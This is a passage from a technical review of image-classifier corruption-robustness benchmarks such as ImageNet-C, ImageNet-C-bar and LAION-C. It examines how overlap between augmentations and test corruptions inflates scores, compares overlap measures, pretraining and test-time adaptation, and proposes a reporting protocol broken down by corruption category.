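Noise augmentation adds about 12 points on CIFAR-10-C but only three on the dissimilar corruptions, and the results on CIFAR-100 are similar. Excluding the test noises by name therefore leaves most of the advantage.

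Random Erasing shows the opposite pattern, adding 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and almost eight on CIFAR-10-C-bar. The larger gain seems to come from near overlap, since CIFAR-10-C-bar includes checkerboards and lines that hide parts of the image, as Random Erasing does. ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar are dissimilar from the original corruptions, but they may still resemble a given augmentation.

A more obvious example is the method in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024), which adds a random wave pattern to each colour channel of the training images. Two of the ten ImageNet-C-bar corruptions are also wave patterns, and one of them, single-frequency noise, is almost the same operation as the augmentation. With a ResNet-18, the method raises accuracy from 32.9% to 35.9% on ImageNet-C and from 34.8% to 41.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. Vaish and colleagues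 mark TrivialAugment, another augmentation in their comparison, as overlapping with ImageNet-C and state that there are no other overlaps. Yet they list both wave corruptions among those with the most evident improvements.

Overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same list includes Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and with a ResNet-50 the gains on the two benchmarks are nearly equal, at 7.0 and 7.7 points. Still, a gain on ImageNet-C-bar from this method is weaker evidence of general robustness than the same gain from AugMix.

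Results on ImageNet-C-bar support both readings of PRIME's small distances. With a ResNet-50, PRIME leads AugMix by 6.7 points on ImageNet-C (55.0% against 48.3% accuracy) and by 3.1 points on ImageNet-C-bar (49.6% against 46.5%), so a little under half of its lead carries over to dissimilar corruptions.

ImageNet-C-bar also lacks blur and weather corruptions. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) sorts its ten corruptions into six noise and four digital ones. It therefore can't replace a non-noise score on ImageNet-C, and a non-noise score on ImageNet-C-bar itself would cover only four corruptions. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes the new corruptions as perceptually dissimilar but conceptually similar to the old ones, which fits blue sample noise better than checkerboard. *LAION-C* (2025) finds that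 current models average close to 60% accuracy or more on ImageNet-C, and argues that it may no longer be hard enough to test them. The same may apply to ImageNet-C-bar, since Mintun matched its difficulty to that of ImageNet-C.

### The overlapping score

Laugros and colleagues measure overlap by training on each corruption and testing on the other. They first define a network's robustness to a corruption c as

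R(c) = accuracy on images with c / accuracy on clean images

They then train three identical networks, one on clean images only, one with corruption 1 added to half of each batch, and one with corruption 2 added in the same way. Write R₀, R₁ and R₂ for the robustness of these networks. The overlapping score is

O = max{ 0, ½ · [ (R₁(c₂) − R₀(c₂)) / (R₂(c₂) − R₀(c₂)) + (R₂(c₁) − R₀(c₁)) / (R₁(c₁) − R₀(c₁)) ] }

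The first fraction is how much training on corruption 1 helps on corruption 2, divided by how much training on corruption 2 itself helps. The second fraction swaps the two corruptions. If the corruptions are the same, both fractions and the score are 1. If training on either one doesn't help with the other, the score is 0.

Vasiljevic and colleagues' blur experiment has all the numbers needed for an example, although they fine-tuned their networks and reported top-5 accuracy. Let corruption 1 be strong defocus and corruption 2 camera shake. Dividing each accuracy by the same network's accuracy on sharp images gives:

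| Training | R on strong defocus | R on camera shake |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.671 | 0.759 |
| Sharp + strong defocus | 0.966 | 0.875 |
| Sharp + camera shake | 0.909 | 0.980 |

The two fractions are

(0.875 − 0.759) / (0.980 − 0.759) = 0.52

(0.909 − 0.671) / (0.966 − 0.671) = 0.81

and the overlapping score is their average, 0.67. Training on camera shake gives four fifths of the benefit of training on defocus, while defocus gives only half the benefit in the other direction. The score combines these into one number, so the difference disappears.

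Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a 100-class version of ImageNet. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, overlapped significantly with one another. The ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks gave very similar results.

They concluded that ImageNet-C is unbalanced, because a network that handles one texture-damaging corruption gets credit for several. To test this, they compared the eight corruptions that contribute most to the overlap (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation) with the other seven. They also searched for corruptions that don't overlap with ImageNet-C at all, and found two. Border covers the edges of the picture with a single shade, and obstruction covers a random square. The values are CEs for ResNet-50s, so lower is better.

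| Training | Eight overlapping | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT 3x3 | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

ANT improves by 21 points on the first group and 5 on the second. Every other method, including AugMix, also gains more on the first group, so noise training doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Part of the difference may be because the plain network starts with a higher CE on the first group, which leaves more room to improve.

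On border and obstruction, however, ANT, DeepAugment and Stylized ImageNet all do worse than the plain network, by three to nine points, and only AugMix avoids a loss. A good score on ImageNet-C therefore does not guarantee that a classifier will recognize a sign half hidden behind a post.

### Choosing corruptions for a benchmark

Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already there. This rule would leave at most one of the three noises in ImageNet-C, which would reduce the problem with noise training but not remove it. Speckle training lowers the three noise CEs by about 31 points each and the 12 others by 35 points in total. With only one noise in the benchmark, the average gain from speckle training would fall from 8.5 points to about 5, and noise would still account for almost half of it.

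The rule would also remove most of the blurs, which seems too strict because people care about more than one kind of blur. In a follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) replaced the rule with a balance between groups. They calculated overlapping scores for 40 corruptions and sorted the corruptions into six groups, so that those in the same group overlap with the other corruptions in similar ways. Five of the groups correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture.

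Gaussian noise and multiplicative noise, which includes speckle noise, both fall into the fine-grained group. Laugros and colleagues checked the groups on 21 existing networks and found that robustness to two corruptions from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different groups. This is good evidence against treating multiplicative noise as unseen after training on Gaussian noise, or the reverse.

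They then generated thousands of benchmarks and measured how well results on each predicted the same networks' loss of accuracy on five sets of natural images, including ImageNet-R and a set of sketches. For benchmarks with six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.67 when the corruptions came from two groups and 0.72 when they came from all six. For those with 12 corruptions, it was 0.74 when the corruptions were divided evenly among the groups and 0.68 when the division was most uneven. An even benchmark of 18 corruptions reached 0.75, while neither ImageNet-C nor ImageNet-P exceeded about 0.70. The improvement is modest and not universal, since both older benchmarks were better at predicting results on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet.

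Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from their own tests that ImageNet-C does track real-world corruptions, while *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* concludes the opposite. Mintun suggests the two findings are compatible, because results should carry over when the artificial and natural changes resemble each other, as artificial and real blur do, and the two studies used different sets of both. This remains a hypothesis, since none of these studies measured how similar the artificial and natural changes were.

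### Differences between the two measures

The minimal sample distance takes much less computation than the overlapping score. It needs one trained network, and testing another augmentation requires no further training. On CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues could calculate the features of a set of augmentations in about an hour on one graphics processor. The overlapping score needs a separately trained network for each corruption. Laugros and colleagues trained 30 networks for ImageNet-C, which took two weeks on a single processor of the same type, even with only 100 classes.

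They applied their score only to pairs of corruptions, but the formula would also work for any augmentation that can be applied to test images. This would be a useful check on DeepAugment and would need only one new network, because the networks for the test corruptions could be reused.

The minimal sample distance is also asymmetric, so it suits checking whether training has covered the test. It is measured from a broad augmentation to a narrow corruption, and swapping the two would change the result. The overlapping score is symmetric, which suits benchmark design but can hide cases where training on one corruption helps with another but not the reverse.

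The score can also hide cases where training on one corruption lowers accuracy on another. Gaussian training lowers accuracy on fog in several studies, which makes one of the two fractions negative. If the average is also negative, the formula replaces it with zero, the same score an unrelated pair would get. The fractions are also unreliable when training on a corruption barely improves robustness to it, because the denominator is then close to zero. This is most likely for mild corruptions such as brightness, where a plain network already does well.

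Both the overlapping score and the minimal sample distance depend on the strength of the corruption. Geirhos and colleagues found almost no transfer between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise at extreme levels, so an overlapping score from their networks would be near zero, while milder noise could give a high one. The minimal sample distance also depends on the number of samples. Drawing more samples can reduce this distance but never increase it, so two augmentations can be compared fairly only if the same number of samples is drawn from each.

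The minimal sample distance also can't detect robustness that comes from something other than similar images. Saikia and colleagues' smoothness penalty improves results on noise without changing the training images, so the distance would be the same with and without it. The overlapping score, by contrast, reflects any transfer between two corruptions, whatever the cause. A high score between noise and blur could mean that the images look alike or that training on either one makes the network rely less on fine detail.

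## Comparison with larger models, pretraining and test-time adaptation

Researchers can also lower a classifier's mCE without noise augmentation by making the network larger, training it on more photographs or adapting it to the test images. A fair comparison with noise training depends on which images each network has processed before it makes its predictions.

| Approach | What it uses beyond ordinary ImageNet training | Contact with the test corruptions |
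|---|---|---|
| Larger network | nothing | only the flaws in ImageNet's own photographs |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | about 14 million labelled photographs | unknown, probably some natural grain and compression |
| Instagram pretraining | about a billion photographs with hashtags | unknown, probably more, including filters |
| Speckle training | speckle noise on ImageNet photographs | a near match for three of the 15 |
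| Test-time adaptation | the test images without their labels | the exact corruptions |

### Larger networks

A larger network makes the cleanest comparison because it trains on the same photographs as the baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues report an mCE of 76.7 for the ResNet-50, with 25.5 million weights, and 69.3 for a ResNet-152, with 60 million. The table, calculated from their results, shows how far the average CE falls in each category. Squeeze-and-excitation modules are small additions to a network that reweight its features using information from the whole image.

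| Change | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Noise share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 76.7 → 69.3 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 20% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation on ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 68.2 | 16.7 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 39% |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining on ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 65.8 | 19.0 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 14.8 | 35% |
| Instagram pretraining on ResNeXt-101 | 66.7 → 51.7 | 19.3 | 9.5 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 26% |

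The ResNet-152 improves by similar amounts in every category. Noise accounts for 20% of its gain, the same as its share of the benchmark.

A ResNet-50 trained with speckle noise has a slightly lower mCE than the ResNet-152 (68.3 against 69.3), but its average CE on the non-noise corruptions is almost five points higher (72.8 against 68.1). ANT 3x3 has an mCE six points lower than the ResNet-152's but still does about a point worse on the non-noise corruptions. Someone who mainly expects fog or motion blur would probably do better with the larger network, although it needs more computation per image.

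Squeeze-and-excitation modules add no noise or extra data, yet 39% of their gain comes from the noise corruptions. DeepAugment's similar share is therefore even weaker evidence that its augmentations overlap with the test corruptions, but the share for speckle training is still far higher, at 72%.

Making the network larger continues to help. In their second codebase, Hendrycks and colleagues got an mCE of 80.6 with 50 layers, 74.0 with 152 and 68.5 with 500. Larger networks are also more accurate on clean images, where error falls from 23.9% for the ResNet-50 to 21.7% for the ResNet-152, so some of the improvement on corrupted images comes from better recognition in general.

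### Pretraining on more photographs

In pretraining, a network learns from a larger collection before it continues training on ImageNet. ImageNet-21K has about ten times as many labelled images as the standard training set, in roughly 21,000 classes. Pretraining on it gives the ResNet-50 an mCE of 65.8, close to AugMix's 65.3. The gain is largest on noise, although the photographs had no added noise.

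Results from pretraining on Instagram pictures are harder to interpret. People post compressed, filtered and badly lit photographs, so the network has probably been trained on images resembling several of the test corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same problem with ImageNet-R, where Instagram pretraining cuts the ResNeXt-101's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram has many artistic renditions, and they conclude that they cannot tell whether ImageNet-R is new to the network without examining the training images. Without that examination, we also cannot tell whether the noise corruptions are new to it.

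Training on generated images offers an indirect check, since these should contain little sensor grain or motion blur. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares SynCLR, a network trained on generated images, with networks trained on real ones. SynCLR is more accurate on clean images than MoCo v3, which was trained on real photographs (80.5% against 76.7%), but much less accurate under shot noise (43.2% against 57.1%). It is also 11 points behind on motion blur and six on snow. The paper attributes this to real datasets already containing these corruptions. That is plausible, but generated images differ from photographs in other ways, and one network trained on real images, MAE, keeps a slightly smaller share of its clean accuracy under shot noise than SynCLR does.

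Augmentation can compete with pretraining on very large datasets. With DeepAugment and AugMix together, the ResNeXt-101 reaches an mCE of 44.5, compared with 51.7 after Instagram pretraining. Noise corruptions account for about 42% of that lead, but the augmented network is also better on the other corruptions (46.9 against 52.1). The Instagram network is level or slightly ahead only on weather.

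### Adapting to the test images

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, let the network use the corrupted test images themselves, though not their labels. Their method relies on batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each internal feature z of the network:

normalised value = (z − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training images. A corruption changes both, so the rescaled features no longer have the mean of zero and spread of one that later layers expect. Schneider and colleagues recalculate the statistics from n test images with the same corruption and severity, and blend them with the old ones:

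μ = [N / (N + n)] · μ_train + [n / (N + n)] · μ_test

They blend the variance σ² in the same way. A larger N gives the training statistics more weight. With N = 16, a single test image gets a weight of 1/17, or about 6%, and eight images together get a third. The method doesn't change the network's learned weights or use any test labels.

Even one test image lowers the plain ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. The table shows the mCEs with more.

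| Training | No adaptation | 8 test images | Thousands of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ANT 3x3 | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

With full adaptation, a network that had no special training outperforms an unadapted ANT network. This comparison is fair for deciding how to handle a stream of similarly corrupted images, but it doesn't show that the plain network copes better with unfamiliar corruptions. Adaptation also moves ANT 3x3 from 1.9 points ahead of AugMix to 2.6 points behind. Noise training may already correct some of the shift that adaptation would otherwise remove, though these averages alone aren't enough to confirm it.

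The method depends on the test images sharing the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruption types and severities, adaptation lowered the ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. They argue that a constant corruption is realistic in many applications, such as scans from one hospital machine or a car driving through a sandstorm. They also argue that papers should report adapted scores alongside the usual ones. They chose N using the four extra corruptions, as the benchmark intends.

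Adaptation barely helps the Instagram-trained ResNeXt-101 (51.7 before, 51.6 after) and makes a larger version slightly worse. Schneider and colleagues suggest that pretraining on so much data, 3.5 billion pictures by their count, removes the shift in the network's statistics. This could be because the pictures already contained the corruptions or because the network learned more stable features.

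Some methods continue training on the test inputs. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) is an example that still uses ImageNet-C as a benchmark.

### LAION-C

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues argue that if networks trained on web images have already seen noise and blur, testing them on unfamiliar corruptions requires stranger ones. Their benchmark is named after LAION, a family of datasets of captioned web images. They searched one of these, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures resembling every category, including noise.

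They also measured the distance between LAION and each benchmark using FID, which compares the mean and spread of two image sets in a network's feature space. The FID was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C. Both values include ordinary differences between ImageNet photographs and web pictures, so only the difference between the two values is informative. Neither the search nor the FID shows how many noisy pictures LAION contains or how strong the noise is.

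LAION-C has six distortions, each at five strengths:

- mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image
- glitched: strips of the image and its colour channels shift sideways
- vertical lines: short coloured line segments redraw the image
- geometric shapes: circles, stars and squares cover it
- stickers: patches from other photographs cover it
- luminance checkerboard: neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker

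The task is to sort the images into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person judged 600 images, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one and two more seconds to choose a class. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the "best person" row gives the highest individual score on each distortion.

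| | Average | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 88.2 |
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 |
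| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and are no longer close to the state of the art. The main result is that the best networks outscored the best people on average, but some distortions contributed much more to this than others. EVA-G is far ahead of the best person on shapes, stickers and the checkerboard but behind on the other three distortions.

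The shape and sticker scores also need some caution, because the paper's breakdown by strength implies that the ViT-H averaged about 12% on shapes and 45% on stickers, while its main results give 64.4% and 24.6%. Without those two distortions, EVA-G still leads the best person by 67.6% to 63.9%, but only because of the checkerboard distortion.

Low scores on these images could mean that the distortions had destroyed the objects. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6% on mosaic and from 51.2 to 93.6% on vertical lines, so most of the information was still there. These gains also clearly show the effect of training on the same distortions used in the test, and Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

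Pretraining can resemble the test corruptions even when a model isn't trained with similar augmentations. Li and colleagues suggest that networks such as EVA handle hidden objects well because they learned to fill in masked parts of images during pretraining. Such masking would be a near match for test corruptions that cover objects with stickers or shapes, much as speckle noise is for Gaussian noise.

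Across 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means the two benchmarks put about 83% of pairs of networks in the same order. ImageNet-C is therefore still quite informative about web-trained networks, even if it no longer tests them on unfamiliar images. LAION-C has no pixel noise, so it complements ImageNet-C's noise category but doesn't replace it.

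### Noise in current vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on 49 kinds of image change. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four model families lost at the highest severity on MMBench, whose multiple-choice questions depend heavily on the picture.

| Change to the image | Qwen3-VL | Molmo2 | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 |
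|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 5.6 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 24.7 | 26.3 | 23.5 |
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 32.1 |

JPEG compression lowered the scores of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 by less than one point. Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models tolerate noise fairly well but are fragile when an image is resampled or warped. They recommend training on geometric changes and on each model family's weaknesses rather than on generic noise augmentation.

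However, the comparison between noise and upsampling depends on the settings. Saxena and colleagues chose the strengths for each corruption separately, so "high" upsampling may remove more information than "high" noise. Differences between model families are more reliable because all the models were tested on the same images. Noise reduces the performance of two families more than twice as much as that of the other two, so we can't assume that a current model handles it well. The benchmark's mCE isn't comparable with mCE on ImageNet-C, because the benchmark's score covers all 49 changes and uses one of the tested models as its reference.

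*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also finds vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain them. But Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise affect the models more, as do some blurs and snow. Having noisy pictures in a huge training set evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. For some specialised tasks, noise has only a small effect. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), the strongest Gaussian noise lowered one image-forensics model's F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) only from 0.907 to 0.892.

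### Do the gains carry over to natural images?

The most prominent sceptics are Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models and argued that most studies confuse robustness with general accuracy. A better classifier usually does better on every test set, including new ones. They therefore define

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

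where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed images, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the changed images that one would expect from ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. They estimate β by fitting a curve to models trained without any robustness method.

Suppose that ordinary models with 76% standard accuracy typically score 64% on a new test, and those with 79% score 67%. A larger network that raises standard accuracy from 76% to 79% and the new test score from 64% to 67% adds no effective robustness. An augmentation that raises the new test score to 67% while standard accuracy stays at 76% adds three points of effective robustness.

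A method can lower both accuracies and still have positive effective robustness, because the model can end up above the curve. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ from adding the method to a model. On a test of neighbouring video frames, for example, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50s by an average of 8.5 points.

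Their main evidence against synthetic benchmarks is a comparison with ImageNet-V2. Among models with a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2's new photographs. Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural test sets, but the gains were small and inconsistent.

Hendrycks and colleagues replied with ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images, on which augmentation clearly helps. They call ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness", but their blur results support a weaker version of that claim. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers error on artificial blurs from 65 to 45%, but on real blurry photographs only from 58.7 to 51.7%. AugMix alone lowers artificial blur error by 11 points and ImageNet-21K pretraining lowers it by six, but they lower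 real blur error by similar amounts, 4.3 and 3.9 points. AugMix's overlaid copies may resemble the artificial blurs more than the real ones, which would explain this result, but the comparison is rough with 1,000 photographs.

The two groups agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-R (11.2 points), and Hendrycks and colleagues' own results on shopfronts and clothing support the sceptics. They mainly disagree about which natural changes should count. If Mintun is right that gains carry over between similar changes, there is little reason to expect training on noise or blur to help on ImageNet-V2. Neither group tested naturally noisy photographs, so we still don't know from their work whether gains on artificial noise carry over to real sensor noise.

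Newer evidence is also mixed. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. Average performance on artificial corruptions correlated very strongly with performance on ACDC, a set of real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. But the artificial and real conditions match unusually well here, and raw scores can also correlate because better models do better on everything, a problem that effective robustness is meant to solve.

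Results for large general-purpose image networks suggest the opposite. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several by training a simple classifier on each network's fixed features. The first three columns show accuracy in percent, while lower is better on ImageNet-C. ObjectNet is a set of everyday objects in varied scenes.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
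| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 79.0 | 19.6 |

DINOv2 beats SigLIP 2 by six points on ImageNet-C but trails it by 11 on ImageNet-R and 12 on ObjectNet. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are within about a point of each other on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet but ten points apart on ImageNet-C. These networks differ in size, training data and method, so the causes of these gaps can't be determined from the table. Still, the gaps show that an ImageNet-C score is a poor substitute for testing on the natural images of interest.

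## Reporting results by category

Category averages show whether a method gained on noise corruptions that resemble its training images or on everything else, which a single mCE can't show. Published results are detailed enough to calculate them. The table below gives mean CEs for ResNet-50s, calculated from the values that Hendrycks and colleagues list in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. The rows for Gaussian training and ANT 3x3 come from Rusak and colleagues, whose plain network has the same 15 CEs as theirs, so all seven rows share a baseline. Lower CEs are better.

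| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | 12 non-noise | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.7 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 67.0 | 75.3 | 65.5 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 69.3 |
| Speckle | 51.0 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 73.3 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| AugMix | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 46.3 | 71.5 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 64.5 |
| ANT 3x3 | 39.3 | 74.0 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 63.4 |
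| DeepAugment | 48.7 | 68.3 | 58.3 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 60.4 |

### Rankings that depend on noise

Training with speckle noise gives a better mCE than training on Stylized ImageNet (68.3 against 69.3), but only because it does 16 points better on the noise corruptions. It does worse on blur, weather and digital corruptions, and when noise is excluded its mCE is almost three points worse (72.8 against 69.9).

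The ranking of ANT 3x3 and AugMix also reverses when the noise corruptions are excluded. In Rusak and colleagues' results, ANT 3x3 is more accurate overall (50.4% against 48.3%) but less accurate on the non-noise corruptions (47.0% against 50.4%). Most of AugMix's advantage on the non-noise corruptions comes from the blurs, where it averages 46.5% against 40%, and from contrast, where it scores 51% against 41%. The two are nearly level on weather.

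DeepAugment is in first place either way. Leaving out noise doubles its lead over ANT, from three points to six.

Whether two methods change places depends on how much noise counts in the average. Suppose one method is ahead by a points on noise and behind by b points on everything else. The two are level when noise has the weight

w = b / (a + b)

For speckle training against Stylized ImageNet, a is 16.0 and b is 2.8, so the break-even weight w is about 15%. Noise makes up 20% of ImageNet-C, just enough to put speckle training ahead. The break-even weight is about 14% for ANT against AugMix, 33% for speckle training against AugMix, and 39% for ANT against DeepAugment. ANT is probably a better choice than DeepAugment for someone who expects half their pictures to be noisy, provided that the noise resembles the benchmark's. If they expect only one noisy picture in ten, AugMix is a better choice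 than ANT.

Averaging the four category means makes the problem slightly worse. Noise has three corruptions and the other categories have four each, so this average raises the weight of noise from 20% to 25%. Speckle training's lead over Stylized ImageNet would grow from 1.0 to 1.9 points.

### Is it enough to drop the noise corruptions?

The simplest remedy is to report only the non-noise score. Then nobody has to decide how similar an augmentation is to a test noise, and readers can calculate the score for old papers that list all their results. Excluding the noise corruptions also removes the largest source of inflation in the table above.

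The non-noise score leaves out real gains. Speckle training ranks last of the six methods on that score, but it is 55% accurate on Gaussian noise, compared with 41% for AugMix. That difference matters a great deal to someone choosing a classifier for a night-time camera.

Some training methods improve results on noise corruptions without adding noise to the training images. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) describes training on images altered to hide their content from a classifier. On ImageNet-C, this training helped mainly with the noise corruptions, and it helped more as the noise got stronger. The paper suggests that some obfuscations remove information much as noise does. The gain could count as near overlap or as useful generalisation, but in either case a score that excludes the noise corruptions would leave out most of it.

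The remedy also leaves noise-like corruptions in the average, especially glass blur, but this has little effect on the ranking. Among the methods in the table, dropping glass blur as well only swaps ANT and Gaussian training, which score about the same anyway.

A bigger problem is that other categories can also overlap with training augmentations, so the choice of which category to leave out can decide the result. AugMix's blended copies can resemble blur, so a supporter of speckle training could ask to leave out the blurs instead of noise. Over the remaining noise, weather and digital corruptions, AugMix has a mean CE of 64.9 and speckle training 65.1. With noise left out and blur left in, AugMix is almost eight points ahead.

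The non-noise score also includes contrast and brightness, and some well-known models train on them. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) notes that both operations appear in its augmentation, RandAugment, as well as in ImageNet-C. According to the paper, the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images uses them too. In Hendrycks and colleagues' results, Instagram pretraining helps more with contrast than with any other corruption, lowering its CE from 66 to 41. Part of that gain may come from training on the same operation used in the test, but a non-noise score would give the network full credit for it.

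Papers should report the non-noise score alongside the noise score, not instead of it. In an early experiment, Hendrycks and Dietterich removed noise from the test images before classifying them. This helped on the noise corruptions but slightly blurred the other images, and the losses there cancelled the gain. A reader who saw only the non-noise score would think denoising was purely harmful, and one who saw only mCE couldn't tell that it had worked on noise.

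### A reporting protocol

A paper that proposes or tests an augmentation should report:

1. the result for each of the 15 corruptions, and whether it is a CE, an error rate or an accuracy
2. the four category means, the non-noise score and the overall average
3. every known overlap, exact or near, for each corruption
4. a tuned noise baseline
5. results on corruptions that are unlike the training images
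6. a plain network trained with the same code
7. the version of the test files and how the images were resized or cropped
8. the average and spread of several training runs

Category means, like mCE, can hide worse results on individual corruptions. Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 improves the mean CE on weather corruptions from 69.0 to 67.3 but worsens the CE on fog from 66 to 69. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *The Many Faces of Robustness* is a more extreme case. Among digital corruptions, its CE falls from 77 to 72 on pixelation but rises from 71 to 111 on contrast.

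The 15 CEs also let other researchers calculate accuracies, as the Noisy Student paper did for earlier methods. The mCE alone is not enough, because AlexNet's error differs for each corruption.

Full results also make mistakes easier to find. The text of the AugMix paper gives an mCE of 64.1 for AugMix combined with Stylized ImageNet, but its table gives 64.9. The table's 15 values average to the latter, so the text is wrong. In the *Many Faces* supplement, a table of error rates on blur lists 67, 81, 66 and 74 for the ResNet-152 and an average of 58. The first four numbers are CEs rather than error rates, as the supplement's main table shows.

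**Overlaps.** Rusak and colleagues' brackets mark a whole average, so they don't tell readers which corruptions to discount. Marking overlaps by corruption is more useful:

| Augmentation | Exact overlap | Near overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise | shot and impulse noise, glass blur |
| Speckle noise | none | the three noises, glass blur |
| ANT 3x3 | none | the three noises, possibly snow |
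| AugMix | none | JPEG compression, possibly blurs |
| DeepAugment | none | probably the noises, to an unknown extent |

Two methods that overlap with different test corruptions should be compared on corruptions that neither resembles. For speckle training and AugMix, this means leaving out the noises, the blurs and JPEG compression. On the remaining seven corruptions, the plain network has a mean CE of 72.7, speckle training 70.6 and AugMix 63.9, so AugMix's lead over speckle training does not come only from its overlaps. Seven corruptions are too few for a main score, but this comparison is a good way to check one.

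Comparing ANT only with the plain network would credit the adversary with gains that training on ordinary Gaussian noise can produce. A fair comparison also needs a Gaussian noise baseline, tuned as much as the new method and trained with some clean images in every batch.

Papers can use ImageNet-C-bar to test on corruptions dissimilar to the new augmentation, and note any that overlap with it. A test without artificial corruptions, such as ImageNet-R, is a further check.

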